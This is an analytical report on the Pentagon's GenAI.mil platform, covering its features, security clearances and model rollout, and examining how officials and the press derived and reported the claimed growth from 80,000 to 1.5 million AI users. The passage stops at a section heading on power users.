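# GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's Count of 1.5 Million Users

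## What is GenAI.mil?

GenAI.mil is a website that gives US Department of Defense staff access to commercial generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images in response to typed requests. The department opened the site on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini models, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. The site is for unclassified work, much of it paperwork such as drafting memoranda, summarising regulations and checking contract documents. In May and June 2026, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that the number of AI users in the department had risen from 80,000 to 1.5 million. The significance of that growth depends largely on which tools those users had when they logged in.

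President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that restyled the Department of Defense as the Department of War, though only an act of Congress can officially change the name (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Official documents about GenAI.mil use the new name, while much of the press still uses the old one.

### Access and functions

Almost everyone in the department may use the platform, including service members, civilian employees and contractors. Michael put their number at 3 million when he announced it, according to *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025), an article in the trade news outlet DefenseScoop. Users need a connection to the unclassified network and a common access card, the smart identity card department staff use to log in to their computers, according to Lopez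 (2025) in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, an article for the department's news service. Marines must also use a government-issued machine, according to the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message sent to the whole service in January.

That message also contains an official list of what the platform could do in its early months. The basic function is chat. A user types a request, called a prompt, the model answers, and the platform saves the conversation so the user can return to it. Users can also upload PDF, Word or plain-text files and ask questions about them.

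For those questions the platform uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the uploaded documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The passages guide the answer, but the model can still misread one or leave out the context around it. Olness (2026), in *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, a briefing for the department's technical staff, therefore goes a little too far in saying that this restricts the model to the text of the user's documents. Olness in effect concedes this later by advising users to check the citations and search the original document by hand.

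Web grounding applies the same idea to the internet. The platform looks up web pages, through Google Search in Gemini's case, and the model draws on the results. In its launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the Department of War said that this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, but it gave no measurement to support the claim. Deep research, next on the Marine Corps' list, is a slower mode for larger questions, in which the model typically runs a series of searches and assembles the results into a report.

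GenAI.mil later added Agent Designer, a tool for building agents, which are AI models set up with instructions, documents or tools for a particular task. In January the Marine Corps still listed agent development as a future feature. By spring a DefenseScoop contributor had reviewed the new tool and found that it worked largely as "a customizable chatbot builder". The user writes instructions, uploads reference documents and sets some prompts, then opens a chat with the result. According to Olness, this takes little or no programming, since users can answer a guided series of questions or fill in the settings directly.

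Olness also describes a more ambitious example, which he labels "visionary". In it, an agent reads a contractor's proposal, checks whether the contractor ran the environmental tests that a military standard requires, and then looks up the contractor's record of failed parts in the War Data Platform, the department's central store of logistics, finance and personnel data. An ordinary GenAI.mil agent can be just a saved set of instructions and files, so the department's large agent totals don't necessarily mean it has many agents as capable as the one Olness describes.

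In a review published by DefenseScoop in January 2026, a user called the early version of GenAI.mil an unfinished product. The platform had no lasting file storage, so an analyst had to upload the same reports again for every new query. It could not make images from text. It also lacked an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model, so nobody could link it to mission-planning or logistics programs. The models that arrived in August partly solved the storage problem. ChatGPT came with files and projects, and Grok with workspaces and projects that persist between sessions.

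### What the platform is cleared for

Controlled unclassified information is the government's term for unclassified information that law or policy requires it to protect. Typical examples are export-controlled technical data and some procurement documents. Much of the department's daily work involves such material, so an AI tool that could not accept it would be of limited use to most staff.

The department assigns each commercial cloud service an Impact Level, which sets how sensitive the data it holds may be. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information. Level 5 also covers unclassified national security systems and requires stricter separation from other customers. Level 6 covers secret data. Every model on GenAI.mil is authorized at Impact Level 5, the highest level for unclassified data.

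GenAI.mil runs on NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, which staff use for ordinary email and internet access. Classified work is done on separate networks, SIPRNet for secret material and JWICS for top secret intelligence. Moving a classified document onto NIPRNet is a security violation whatever the purpose. The Marine Corps said in January that the department planned to extend GenAI.mil to networks of higher classification but gave no timeline. The department has pursued AI for classified and combat use as a separate effort.

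Using three networks does not cleanly separate classified from unclassified information. Olness warns of "classification by aggregation," in which facts that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. An engineer who asks a model to match unclassified technical standards against unclassified deployment data may, within seconds, get a picture of the force that should be classified.

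Rules on personal data have loosened over the platform's first year. The Marine Corps' January message barred personally identifiable information, protected health information and anything classified. *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, the Semper Admin Portal's guide for Marines, dates a newer authorization to 29 November 2026. It allows 36 categories of personal information, including Social Security numbers, biometrics and financial details, but still bars health records. A Marine personnel clerk can therefore now do work on the platform that the January rules barred when Michael gave his figures.

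Google Cloud (2025) said at the launch that it never trains its public models on the department's data. OpenAI made a similar commitment in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) and added that the data stay inside the government environment.

### The launch

Michael unveiled the platform on 9 December 2025 at DefenseScoop's DefenseTalks conference. He said 3 million people would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week, "every single one". In a release the same day, the Department of War announced that AI had already reached all desktops in the Pentagon and at American military installations around the world. Both statements concern availability, so neither shows how many people would use the platform.

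Some Pentagon employees first saw the tool as a pop-up on their screens and wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test, Lopez reports. Posters around the building and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that it was real. Hegseth told staff that the tool could help them write documents, ask questions, conduct deep research and format content. He expected every member of the department to log in, learn it and build it into their work immediately, and he wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes the message as a memorandum to department personnel. It covered contractors as well as troops and civilians, and the department offered free training alongside it. Hegseth's instruction gave people a reason to log in from the first day, whether or not they found the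 tool useful.

Hegseth's public language made GenAI.mil sound more military than it is. "The future of American warfare is here, and it's spelled AI," he said in a video on X, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). He added that the software would help the military analyse video and imagery quickly. Google Cloud's announcement of the same deployment fits the platform's security level much better. It described "unclassified business processes" such as summarising policy handbooks, generating compliance checklists, extracting key terms from statements of work and simplifying the onboarding of new staff. The example closest to combat was risk assessments for operational planning.

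### Which models, and when

The department had contracts with four AI companies at launch: Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It said from the start that other models would join Gemini, but they took longer to arrive than its leaders had suggested.

On 12 January 2026, in a speech at SpaceX in Texas, Hegseth said that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. On 9 February the department announced a partnership with OpenAI in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, but gave no date for when staff would be able to use ChatGPT. In mid-June OpenAI said that ChatGPT would debut in "early July", according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. Both products went live on 31 August, as ChatGPT Mil and Grok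 for Government, the latter from a supplier that the department calls Starshield AI. Security testing may explain part of the delay. For models on GenAI.mil, this testing involves the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency, as Military Times (2026) reported, citing a former defense official's account to Defense One.

Press reports differ on when Grok became available on GenAI.mil. Perez, writing for the trade publication MeriTalk in early 2026, listed xAI's government product among the tools that the platform "currently offers". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, from February, also described Grok as already available. Later evidence suggests that it was not. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) described both Grok and ChatGPT as planned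 additions. The Department of War wrote on 31 August that it had "today launched" Grok, and the next day an article by Lopez for its news service, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, described the two as new additions alongside Gemini. A small trial of Grok before August is possible, but more likely the earlier reports treated Hegseth's January promise as already fulfilled.

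When Michael gave his figures in May and June 2026, Gemini was the main model on GenAI.mil and very probably the only one available to most staff. Up to that point, more GenAI.mil users therefore meant more people who had tried Google's product.

GenAI.mil has never offered Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using whatever it bought for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its products off national security systems. Anthropic sued, and Vincent recounts that a federal judge ruled the designation "illegal and baseless" in late August. When the platform expanded a few days later, it still did not include Claude.

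### Who runs it

The Department of War credited GenAI.mil to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team inside its research and engineering office. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, heads that office as undersecretary for research and engineering and oversees the department's work on new technology. He is also the department's chief technology officer.

The other body involved is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose job is to spread data and AI tools across the department. According to Google Cloud, the CDAO selected Gemini, and the contracts with the four AI companies were also the CDAO's. Hegseth named Cameron Stanley as its next head in the January speech at SpaceX. He also brought the department's technology offices together under Michael that month, according to Introl's *Pentagon Integrates Grok AI Across Classified Networks* (2026), though Introl is a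 technology vendor and its blog is a weak source for this claim. In a release on 31 August, the Department of War presented the CDAO and Michael's office as jointly responsible for scaling up the AI tools.

In November 2026, on Trump's orders, the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, or SIO (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Documents from the period of Michael's claim use the old name. Michael was not an independent source for the numbers he quoted, because his own office had built the platform and was promoting it.

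## What did the Pentagon say in May and June 2026, and how was it reported?

Emil Michael gave the user figures publicly at least three times in May and June 2026: to a Senate subcommittee on 19 May, at a special operations convention in Tampa the next day, and at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, on 12 June. He started from 80,000 every time but gave different dates for that number. He also described the users differently, earlier as people who "have used" AI and in June as people using it "every day". The Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), and a Hudson Institute transcript give his exact words. The Tampa figures come from a War Department news story (2026) that paraphrases his numbers.

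| Occasion | Starting figure | Later figure | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May, Senate subcommittee | "the 80,000 before that", meaning before GenAI.mil | 1.4 million who "have used our GenAI tools" | 3 million |
| 20 May, SOF Week, Tampa | An average of about 80,000 AI users before Michael took the job | About 1.5 million AI users | More than 3 million |
| 12 June, Hudson Institute | 80,000 users in December 2025 | 1.5 million "using AI every day" | 3.5 million |

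### The Senate hearing and SOF Week

The Senate hearing was about the department's science and technology budget, and Michael mentioned the count in one sentence of his opening statement. He cited GenAI.mil as an example of quick progress and called it the first department-wide AI platform, "which did not exist before". He said 1.4 million people had used the department's generative AI tools within a few months, compared with 80,000 before.

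This is the most modest version of the claim and the easiest to defend, because it is true even of an employee who logged in once in December out of curiosity about the pop-up. Michael's wording also rules out a reading that later appeared in the press. If GenAI.mil did not exist when the department had 80,000 users, they must have been using something else.

Special Operations Forces (SOF) Week is an annual convention for the military's special operations community and its suppliers. Michael spoke there on a panel about "Lethal AI and Autonomy in Special Operations" with the head of a defense software company and an investor. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Asymmetric Edge* (2026), a long account of the session, covers drones, lasers, supply chains and security clearances but not the user count. The War Department story opens with the count, although it was made up largely of office users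 and so had little to do with the panel's subject. The story reports growth of about 1.42 million users in a year, or 1,775%.

The arithmetic is correct. Going from 80,000 to 1.5 million adds 1,420,000 people, which is 1,775% of the starting number. But both inputs are rounded, and a four-digit percentage makes them look more exact than they are. If "about 80,000" means between 75,000 and 85,000, and "about 1.5 million" means between 1.45 and 1.55 million, the increase is between about 1,600% and 1,970%. With the 1.4 million that Michael had given the senators a day earlier, the increase is 1,650%.

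Nobody explained why the count rose from 1.4 million to 1.5 million overnight. Rounding could explain the difference if the true number was close to 1.45 million. Or Michael may have counted users of the department's generative AI tools on Tuesday and users of any kind of AI on Wednesday. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026), an article published two days later on the trade site ExecutiveGov, added a third figure of more than 1.3 million for GenAI.mil alone. That figure may have been out of date.

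The Tampa version is odd in two more ways. The Senate confirmed Michael in May 2025, so an average from before he took the job dates from that spring or earlier, more than six months before GenAI.mil opened. "Average" is also a strange word for a running total, which only goes up. It suggests a count of people active in a typical day or month, and comparing that count with everyone who has ever logged in would exaggerate the growth. The War Department story gives no period for the average, so readers can't tell from it whether this happened.

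### The Hudson Institute

At Hudson, the interviewer, Dan Patt, asked about GenAI.mil, which he described as a chat interface for the whole department. Michael first criticised the previous administration, saying it had lacked an action plan for AI. He then gave the starting figure, for December 2025, as "80,000 users out of three and a half million people in the department".

Michael said staff had not known where to find AI or what they could use it for, and the rules were unclear, "so we just blew through that". The department launched Gemini on its unclassified network, and he said 1.5 million people were now "using AI every day". He attributed this partly to people already using chatbots at home and knowing what they could do, so the department only had to give them one at work. It then circulated case studies of how staff were using it.

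He said the department was catching up with "what's basic in the commercial world". The users he had in mind were average employees rather than troops in a combat command.

The new date shortens the rise from about a year in the May version to six months in the June version, doubling the implied pace. It also fits poorly with the criticism of the previous administration, because by December 2025 President Trump had been back in office for almost eleven months and Michael had been in his job for more than six. A low figure from that month therefore reflects on them as well as on their predecessors.

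The larger workforce figure lowers the share of users from half to about 43%. The new figure doesn't look like a deliberate correction, because Michael spoke of "a department of three million people" later in the same conversation, while discussing the dispute with Anthropic.

"Every day" is the most important change and the hardest to believe. By Michael's own account, 1.4 million people had used the tools at least once as of 19 May. For 1.5 million to be daily users by 12 June, nearly all of those people would have had to be using the tools daily within 24 days, including those who had tried the platform once and left. It is much more likely that "every day" was loose wording in a live conversation.

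The department's written statements also support this. On 23 June, when the CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool for department policies, onto GenAI.mil, it wrote that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform, returning to wording like Michael's in the Senate. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* that in September the department counted about half a million "power users", its informal term for people who use generative AI nearly every day.

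### How AI users became GenAI.mil users

The first coverage stayed close to the department's text. MilitarySpot's *DoW's AI Use Up 1,775% in Past Year* (2026) reproduced the Tampa story, and Smith repeated the percentage. Unlike the later articles, Smith also gave separate numbers for the department's AI users and GenAI.mil's users.

After the Hudson event, reporting began to treat the two groups as one. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, published the same day, applies the 1.5 million to the platform in its headline and first sentence, although Michael had said "AI". This did little harm, because Patt had asked about GenAI.mil and the CDAO figure of over 1.6 million, eleven days later, was for the platform itself. For the starting number, DefenseScoop kept Michael's meaning and wrote that there were "just 80,000 AI users in December".

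On 15 June, The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) also applied the starting figure to GenAI.mil, reporting that the platform had 1.5 million daily users, "up from 80,000 at launch". To explain the slow start this implied, the article drew on Michael's remarks about unclear rules. It reported that staff had been confused about GenAI.mil, and that use surged once the department deployed Gemini.

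Events can't have happened in that order, because the War Department's launch release shows that GenAI.mil opened with Gemini. The confusion Michael described came before the launch. The Next Web also wrote that the Pentagon had already added ChatGPT and Grok, but Vincent reported that they did not go live until 31 August.

The mistake is understandable for anyone working from the Hudson remarks without the Senate transcript, which would have cleared it up. In the Hudson remarks, Michael answered a question about GenAI.mil by naming the month it opened, and he didn't say what the 80,000 people had been using.

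Michael described a workforce that had few clear ways to use AI at work and then got one. The Next Web reported that a better model and clearer rules had rescued a struggling platform. That rescue didn't happen, so someone planning a similar rollout could draw the wrong lesson from The Next Web's account.

### How "every day" became "daily users"

In the software business, "daily users" usually means a measured count of the different people who open a product on a given day, often published as an average. Michael gave no such measurement, but The Next Web turned his phrase into "1.5 million daily users" and added that nearly half the workforce "now uses AI daily".

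TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can’*, from 20 June, made the number sound even more certain. It described the platform as "now estimated to have around 1.5 million daily users" but did not say who had made the estimate. The figure probably came from Michael's remark at Hudson.

Other reports did not state daily use as fact. DefenseScoop quoted "every day" as part of Michael's answer, but in its own voice wrote only that personnel were using the platform. Rogelberg (2026), in the 19 June Fortune article *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, left out the daily claim and wrote that the number of people using "commercial AI tools" had grown from 80,000 to 1.5 million. Rogelberg added the word "commercial"; Michael had not said that the first 80,000 were using commercial products, and the department also had its own AI tools before GenAI.mil.

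### Doubts, and the comparison with DOGE

Sceptical reporters mostly questioned the quality of the work. None of these articles explains how the department arrived at 80,000, or how often someone had to use AI to count as a user.

DefenseScoop mentioned experts' warnings about hallucinations and reported Michael's reply that there is risk in everything and that the platform has guardrails. The Next Web made the more specific criticism that the Pentagon had published no error rates, accuracy figures or internal assessment of what GenAI.mil produces. That criticism is fair, despite the outlet's mistakes about the count. However, the same article calls the growth "the fastest enterprise AI rollout in government history" without comparing it with any other rollout.

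Rogelberg was the most doubtful of the reporters and wrote that it was still unclear whether the work was any good. The article presents the growth as a test of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body in which Elon Musk served briefly in 2025. In Rogelberg's account, DOGE began with grand claims about AI and efficiency, and mass layoffs followed, with little evidence of anything else. The article then presents the Pentagon's faster paperwork as a possible late success for the same idea.

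Fortune seems to have made that link itself. DOGE does not appear in Michael's answer about GenAI.mil or in the War Department story from Tampa. Rogelberg offers some grounds for the comparison, writing that AI deployment in government snowballed after DOGE's creation and that technology companies agreed in 2025 to sell their tools to federal agencies at a discount. But GenAI.mil came out of the department's research and engineering office, and the article does not connect DOGE to the decision to build it.

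Fortune's headline also mixes the May and June statements. Its 1,775% figure comes from Tampa, where it referred to growth over a year, but the article describes growth since December and never explains the percentage. The headline says adoption is "still under 50%", which is true only with the larger workforce figure. With the 3 million that Michael used in May, adoption would be exactly 50%.

The article bases its doubts about results on two sources, neither of which measured GenAI.mil. Rogelberg cites a Brookings study of federal agencies, where staff shortages, cautious office cultures and procurement problems had slowed AI adoption. The article also cites a survey in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand. These findings are good reasons to ask whether the same things happen at the Pentagon. The department, which could have supplied its own evidence,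 did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

TechRadar took the opposite view a day later and called the deployment "a success story". Its main caution was that staff must still review what the AI writes before they submit it. The article also attributes its headline quote, "do the best you can", to Michael, but the words do not appear in his Hudson answer about the platform. They would better fit a story told earlier in the year by Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary for science and technology. According to Rogelberg, Glassman told an audience about asking a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil to write a report to Congress. TechRadar probably merged the two men's remarks.

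## Was 80,000 the right starting figure?

The 80,000 figure may be accurate, but it is probably the wrong number to compare with 1.5 million, which is almost certainly a count of everyone who has ever used the department's AI tools. By December 2025, more than 700,000 people had used a single older chatbot, the Air Force's NIPRGPT, so the same kind of count for that month must have been far higher than 80,000. Growth from 700,000 to 1.5 million is about 114%.

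The 1,775% growth is the increase of 1.42 million users divided by the starting figure of 80,000, so it depends heavily on that starting figure. Adding 100,000 people to the final count would raise the growth to 1,900%, while adding them to the starting count instead would cut it to 733%.

### One number, three dates

Officials have dated the 80,000 figure to three different points in 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary in Michael's office, said in September 2026 that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025, Harper reported. The War Department story from SOF Week places the figure before Michael took his job in May. In the transcript of Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Michael dates it to December.

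Those dates can all be right only if the number of AI users in the department stayed the same for eleven months. That is hard to believe, since the Army opened a new AI service that year and gained about 19,000 users in a few weeks. More likely, somebody counted once and officials later reused the number without keeping track of its date.

Mazol's date best fits Michael's criticism of the previous administration because it puts the low figure at the handover. It also means the growth took almost a year and a half, compared with six months in Michael's Hudson version. Mazol works for Michael, so his remark doesn't independently confirm the number.

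Michael discussed the department's AI use at the Reagan National Defense Forum, shortly before GenAI.mil opened, but gave no figure. According to the Reagan Foundation's transcript, *Deterrence by Design* (2025), he said the department was "vastly under utilizing AI" compared with the general population. Another panelist had just asked the audience who used AI every day, and Michael guessed that the same show of hands at the department would be much less impressive.

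### What staff already had

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot that ran on the unclassified network NIPRNet, in June 2024. Leaders wanted to give troops an approved chatbot to keep them from putting sensitive data into public ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The laboratory also wanted to gauge demand before the Air Force bought commercial products. It said at the launch that the tool was free for users and their units.

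People used NIPRGPT mostly to summarise documents, draft them and get help with computer code. According to Military Times (2024), Alexis Bonnell, the laboratory's chief information officer, said most users had tailored it to their own jobs through retrieval-augmented generation. GenAI.mil later offered the same document-search method.

An Air Force spokesperson said that more than 700,000 people across the department had used NIPRGPT during its development and pilot phase, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Air & Space Forces Magazine also attributes the number to an Air Force spokesperson. The two reports show that the service stood by its count, but both rely on that same count, and neither shows how many people came back after a first try.

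The Army had its own chatbot, CamoGPT. Its developers started work in autumn 2023 and deployed it in spring 2024, according to the Army magazine article *Army Intelligence* (Comanse, 2025). A team of about eight people ran it, using free models published by companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. The tool worked on both the unclassified and the secret network and was meant to answer questions using Army material such as doctrine and training manuals. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users. Earlier that year, about 4,000 people used it each day, according to WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*.

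In May 2025 the Army added the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, a service for office work such as drafting press releases and summarising contracting rules. It runs on Ask Sage, a commercial product that lets users choose among models from several companies. After 30 days of free access, users had to ask their organisation for tokens, a form of prepaid credit, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), an announcement that the Workspace drafted from prompts.

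Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said in June that the Workspace had grown from about zero to about 19,000 users in less than 45 days. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion*, which reported the number, noted that the free trial might explain some of the growth. After that count, the department extended the service to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so the total by December was probably higher.

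### Where the 80,000 may have come from

Michael's number is close to one the Air Force Research Laboratory gave in September 2024. The lab said more than 80,000 airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) had experimented with NIPRGPT since June, Military Times reported.

This could be the source of the department's baseline. The number matches and was in circulation four months before the administration changed. Mazol also named the laboratory when he described what staff had been using in January 2025. But no official has connected the two figures, and round numbers often coincide. CamoGPT's figure of 75,000 is nearly as close to "roughly 80,000", and it counts different people using a different tool.

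If the department took its baseline from NIPRGPT's first three months, the comparison with 1.5 million is seriously flawed. The 80,000 would cover one tool and only the Air Force and Space Force, while the 1.5 million covers everyone. The 80,000 figure would also have been out of date by January 2025, because NIPRGPT's total had passed it in September, and CamoGPT's users would have added to that total.

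### How 80,000 and 700,000 can both be true

If the 80,000 was an average of active users, as the wording of the War Department's Tampa story suggests, it is compatible with a lifetime total of 700,000. NIPRGPT ran for about 18 months. If each of its 700,000 users had opened it in only two of those months, about 78,000 people would have been active in an average month.

A gap of this size seems realistic given CamoGPT's numbers. Its 4,000 daily users were about 5% of the 75,000 people it had reached by August 2025. The same share of NIPRGPT's total would be about 37,000 people a day, and more over a week or a month. This is only a rough guide, because the two CamoGPT counts are months apart and soldiers may have used CamoGPT differently from how airmen used NIPRGPT.

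Comparing such an average with a later lifetime total inflates the growth, because a person who tries a chatbot once and never returns stops counting toward the average but still counts toward the total. Suppose NIPRGPT had 80,000 active users and 700,000 lifetime users on the same day. Comparing the two numbers would show growth of 775% even though nobody new had logged in.

The 1.5 million figure is very probably a lifetime total, like Mazol's September 2026 figure of 1.7 million people who "have used" GenAI.mil. So the starting figure has to be a lifetime total too.

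The 80,000 figure might also be correct under a narrower definition. Rogelberg, in Fortune (2026), reads it as counting only users of commercial AI tools, which would leave out CamoGPT and perhaps NIPRGPT. Michael's remark at Hudson that AI "just wasn't available at work" supports this reading, since chatbots of some kind plainly were available. The 1,775% increase would then be correct, but it would measure the spread of commercial products, whereas the department has presented it as growth in AI use as a whole. Mazol's account fits the narrower definition badly, because he spoke of 80,000 people using generative AI and then immediately described the "homebrew, bespoke models" they had.

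### Growth from a comparable baseline

The increase from 700,000 to 1.5 million is 800,000, or about 114%. The true percentage is probably a little lower, because the Air Force said "more than" 700,000.

Adding the Army's tools lowers the growth figure further. NIPRGPT's 700,000 users, CamoGPT's 75,000 and the Workspace's 19,000 total 794,000, and growth from there to 1.5 million is 89%. But that sum counts some people twice. *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025), which the Army published in March 2025, gives guidance on using NIPRGPT and CamoGPT together, so at least some soldiers had probably used both. On the other hand, the Army counts date from mid-2025 and had probably grown by December. The simpler figure of 114% is good enough for most purposes.

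Another option is to keep the 80,000 and change the final figure. If 80,000 was an average of regular users, the most comparable later figure is Mazol's September 2026 estimate of half a million "power users", which gives growth of 525%. If the 80,000 counted people active in a month, 525% may be too low, because many more than half a million people may use GenAI.mil at least monthly.

| Starting figure | Later figure | Growth | Are the two counts alike? |
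|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000, possibly an average of active users | 1.5 million who have ever used AI tools | 1,775% | Probably not |
| 80,000, if they were regular users | 500,000 near-daily users, September 2026 | 525% | Roughly, though the period behind the average is unknown |
| 700,000 who had ever used NIPRGPT | 1.5 million who have ever used AI tools | 114% | Yes, but the start leaves out the Army's tools |
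| 794,000 across NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and the Workspace | 1.5 million who have ever used AI tools | 89% | Yes, but the start counts some people twice |

These percentages don't show how many people first used AI at work through GenAI.mil. If every NIPRGPT user moved to the new platform, about 800,000 of the 1.5 million were newcomers, or fewer if some had used only the Army's tools. If many NIPRGPT users never moved, the number of newcomers was higher, and so was the department's lifetime total of users. Both platforms required a common access card, which identifies its holder, and the Air Force logged activity on NIPRGPT. If it kept those logs, the department may be able to match the two lists of users and count each person once.

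### The department's case for a low baseline

Officials can reasonably argue that the older tools were a poor substitute for what came later. Amanda Bullock, the Air Force laboratory's AI lead, said in late 2024 that NIPRGPT was "at its heart, a research experiment" and that she hoped commercial tools would far surpass it, according to DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*. She also said the laboratory was short of computing power. Garciga criticized the department's habit of building its own AI more bluntly, saying, "Everybody was doing a science project."

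The argument is strongest on how scattered the tools were, and Michael's complaint that staff didn't know where to go for AI was fair. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns, and the Workspace stopped being free after a month. A soldier could have started using NIPRGPT in March, lost it in April, tried the Workspace in May and lost that in June because the unit didn't buy tokens. That soldier would appear in the lifetime totals of both tools without having dependable access to either.

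The term "experimental" only partly fits the tools. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* reports that an Army spokesperson described CamoGPT as initially experimental and said it had caught on because the Army had no service-wide alternative. But by July 2025 the Air Force had authorized NIPRGPT for operational use at Impact Level 5, the same security level as GenAI.mil, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). Staff could use it for real work with controlled unclassified information, but not with personal or export-controlled data.

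The claim that the earlier models were weaker holds best for CamoGPT, which used freely available models and had no internet access. It doesn't hold for the Workspace, where users could already choose OpenAI's models or Google's Gemini in May 2025. NIPRGPT is harder to judge because the Air Force never named its models, but Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that they reportedly included Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Mazol's term "homebrew" therefore describes how the department assembled these services better than the models inside them.

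DefenseScoop reported that some officials thought the older tools useful enough to worry that GenAI.mil would duplicate them. Even if the tools were as limited as Mazol suggests, that would not justify leaving their users out of the baseline. If visiting NIPRGPT once out of curiosity is too little to make someone an AI user, people who did the same with GenAI.mil would also have to be excluded, which would lower the 1.5 million.

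The department could make a better case by comparing the two platforms. NIPRGPT reached 700,000 people in about 18 months, or roughly 39,000 new users a month. GenAI.mil reached about 1.5 million in six months, or roughly 250,000 a month, which is more than six times NIPRGPT's pace.

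## Do 1.5 million people use it every day?

Fewer than 1.5 million people almost certainly use GenAI.mil every day. In September 2026 James Mazol, one of Michael's deputies, said that about half a million people were using generative AI nearly every day, a third of the number Michael gave in June. Prompt totals from the spring suggest that the number was probably even lower when Michael spoke. A report in late September of more than 2 million users in one week suggests higher daily use, but it conflicts with the total Mazol gave that same week.

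### Unique users and daily users

A count of unique users, like NIPRGPT's lifetime total, can only rise, while the number of daily users falls on weekends and holidays and when people lose interest. A platform with 1.5 million unique users could have a million daily users or ten thousand.

The Department of War's written statements all give lifetime totals. On 2 February 2026 an official told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil had had "1.1 million unique users" to date, and a week later the department announced that the platform had passed one million unique users. In a 1 May release about AI on classified networks, the department wrote that over 1.3 million personnel "have used the platform". If the department had measured 1.5 million daily users by June, it would have been odd for the CDAO to omit that from its 23 June statement and give only the much less impressive total of 1.6 million people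 who had ever logged in.

Before Michael, another official's reported remarks had also blurred the difference between current and total users. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) paraphrased Gavin Kliger, the department's chief data officer, as saying in a 23 April interview that more than 1.3 million people were "actively" using the platform. Eight days later, the department's release gave the same number for everyone who had ever used it. Both descriptions could be true only if almost everyone who had tried the platform was still using it.

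### Does the 1.5 million cover only GenAI.mil?

The 1.5 million figure Michael gave at Hudson was for users of "AI", and official figures for GenAI.mil were lower around that time. A LinkedIn post from Michael's office, which CDO Magazine reported on 22 May, gave 1.3 million users. In June, Hegseth still gave the figure as "more than 1.3 million unique users", according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and electronics.

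If all these figures were up to date, some 200,000 people must have been using other AI tools but not GenAI.mil. That is unlikely, because NIPRGPT had closed and the Army's two services had about 94,000 users between them at their last published counts in 2025. The Army's services would have had to double in size without sharing users with GenAI.mil.

The 1.3 million figure was more likely out of date. Kliger had given it in April, and officials were already quoting counts from different dates. On the day of Kliger's interview, Jacob Glassman, another department official, told a conference that the platform had more than 1.2 million "discrete users", as DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

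The department's count of GenAI.mil users rose from 1.3 million on 23 April to 1.6 million on 23 June, about 150,000 a month. If growth was steady, the platform had about 1.43 million users on 20 May and 1.55 million on 12 June. Michael's numbers for May and June therefore look like rounded running totals for GenAI.mil, and Hegseth's June figure looks about a month out of date.

### Half a million power users

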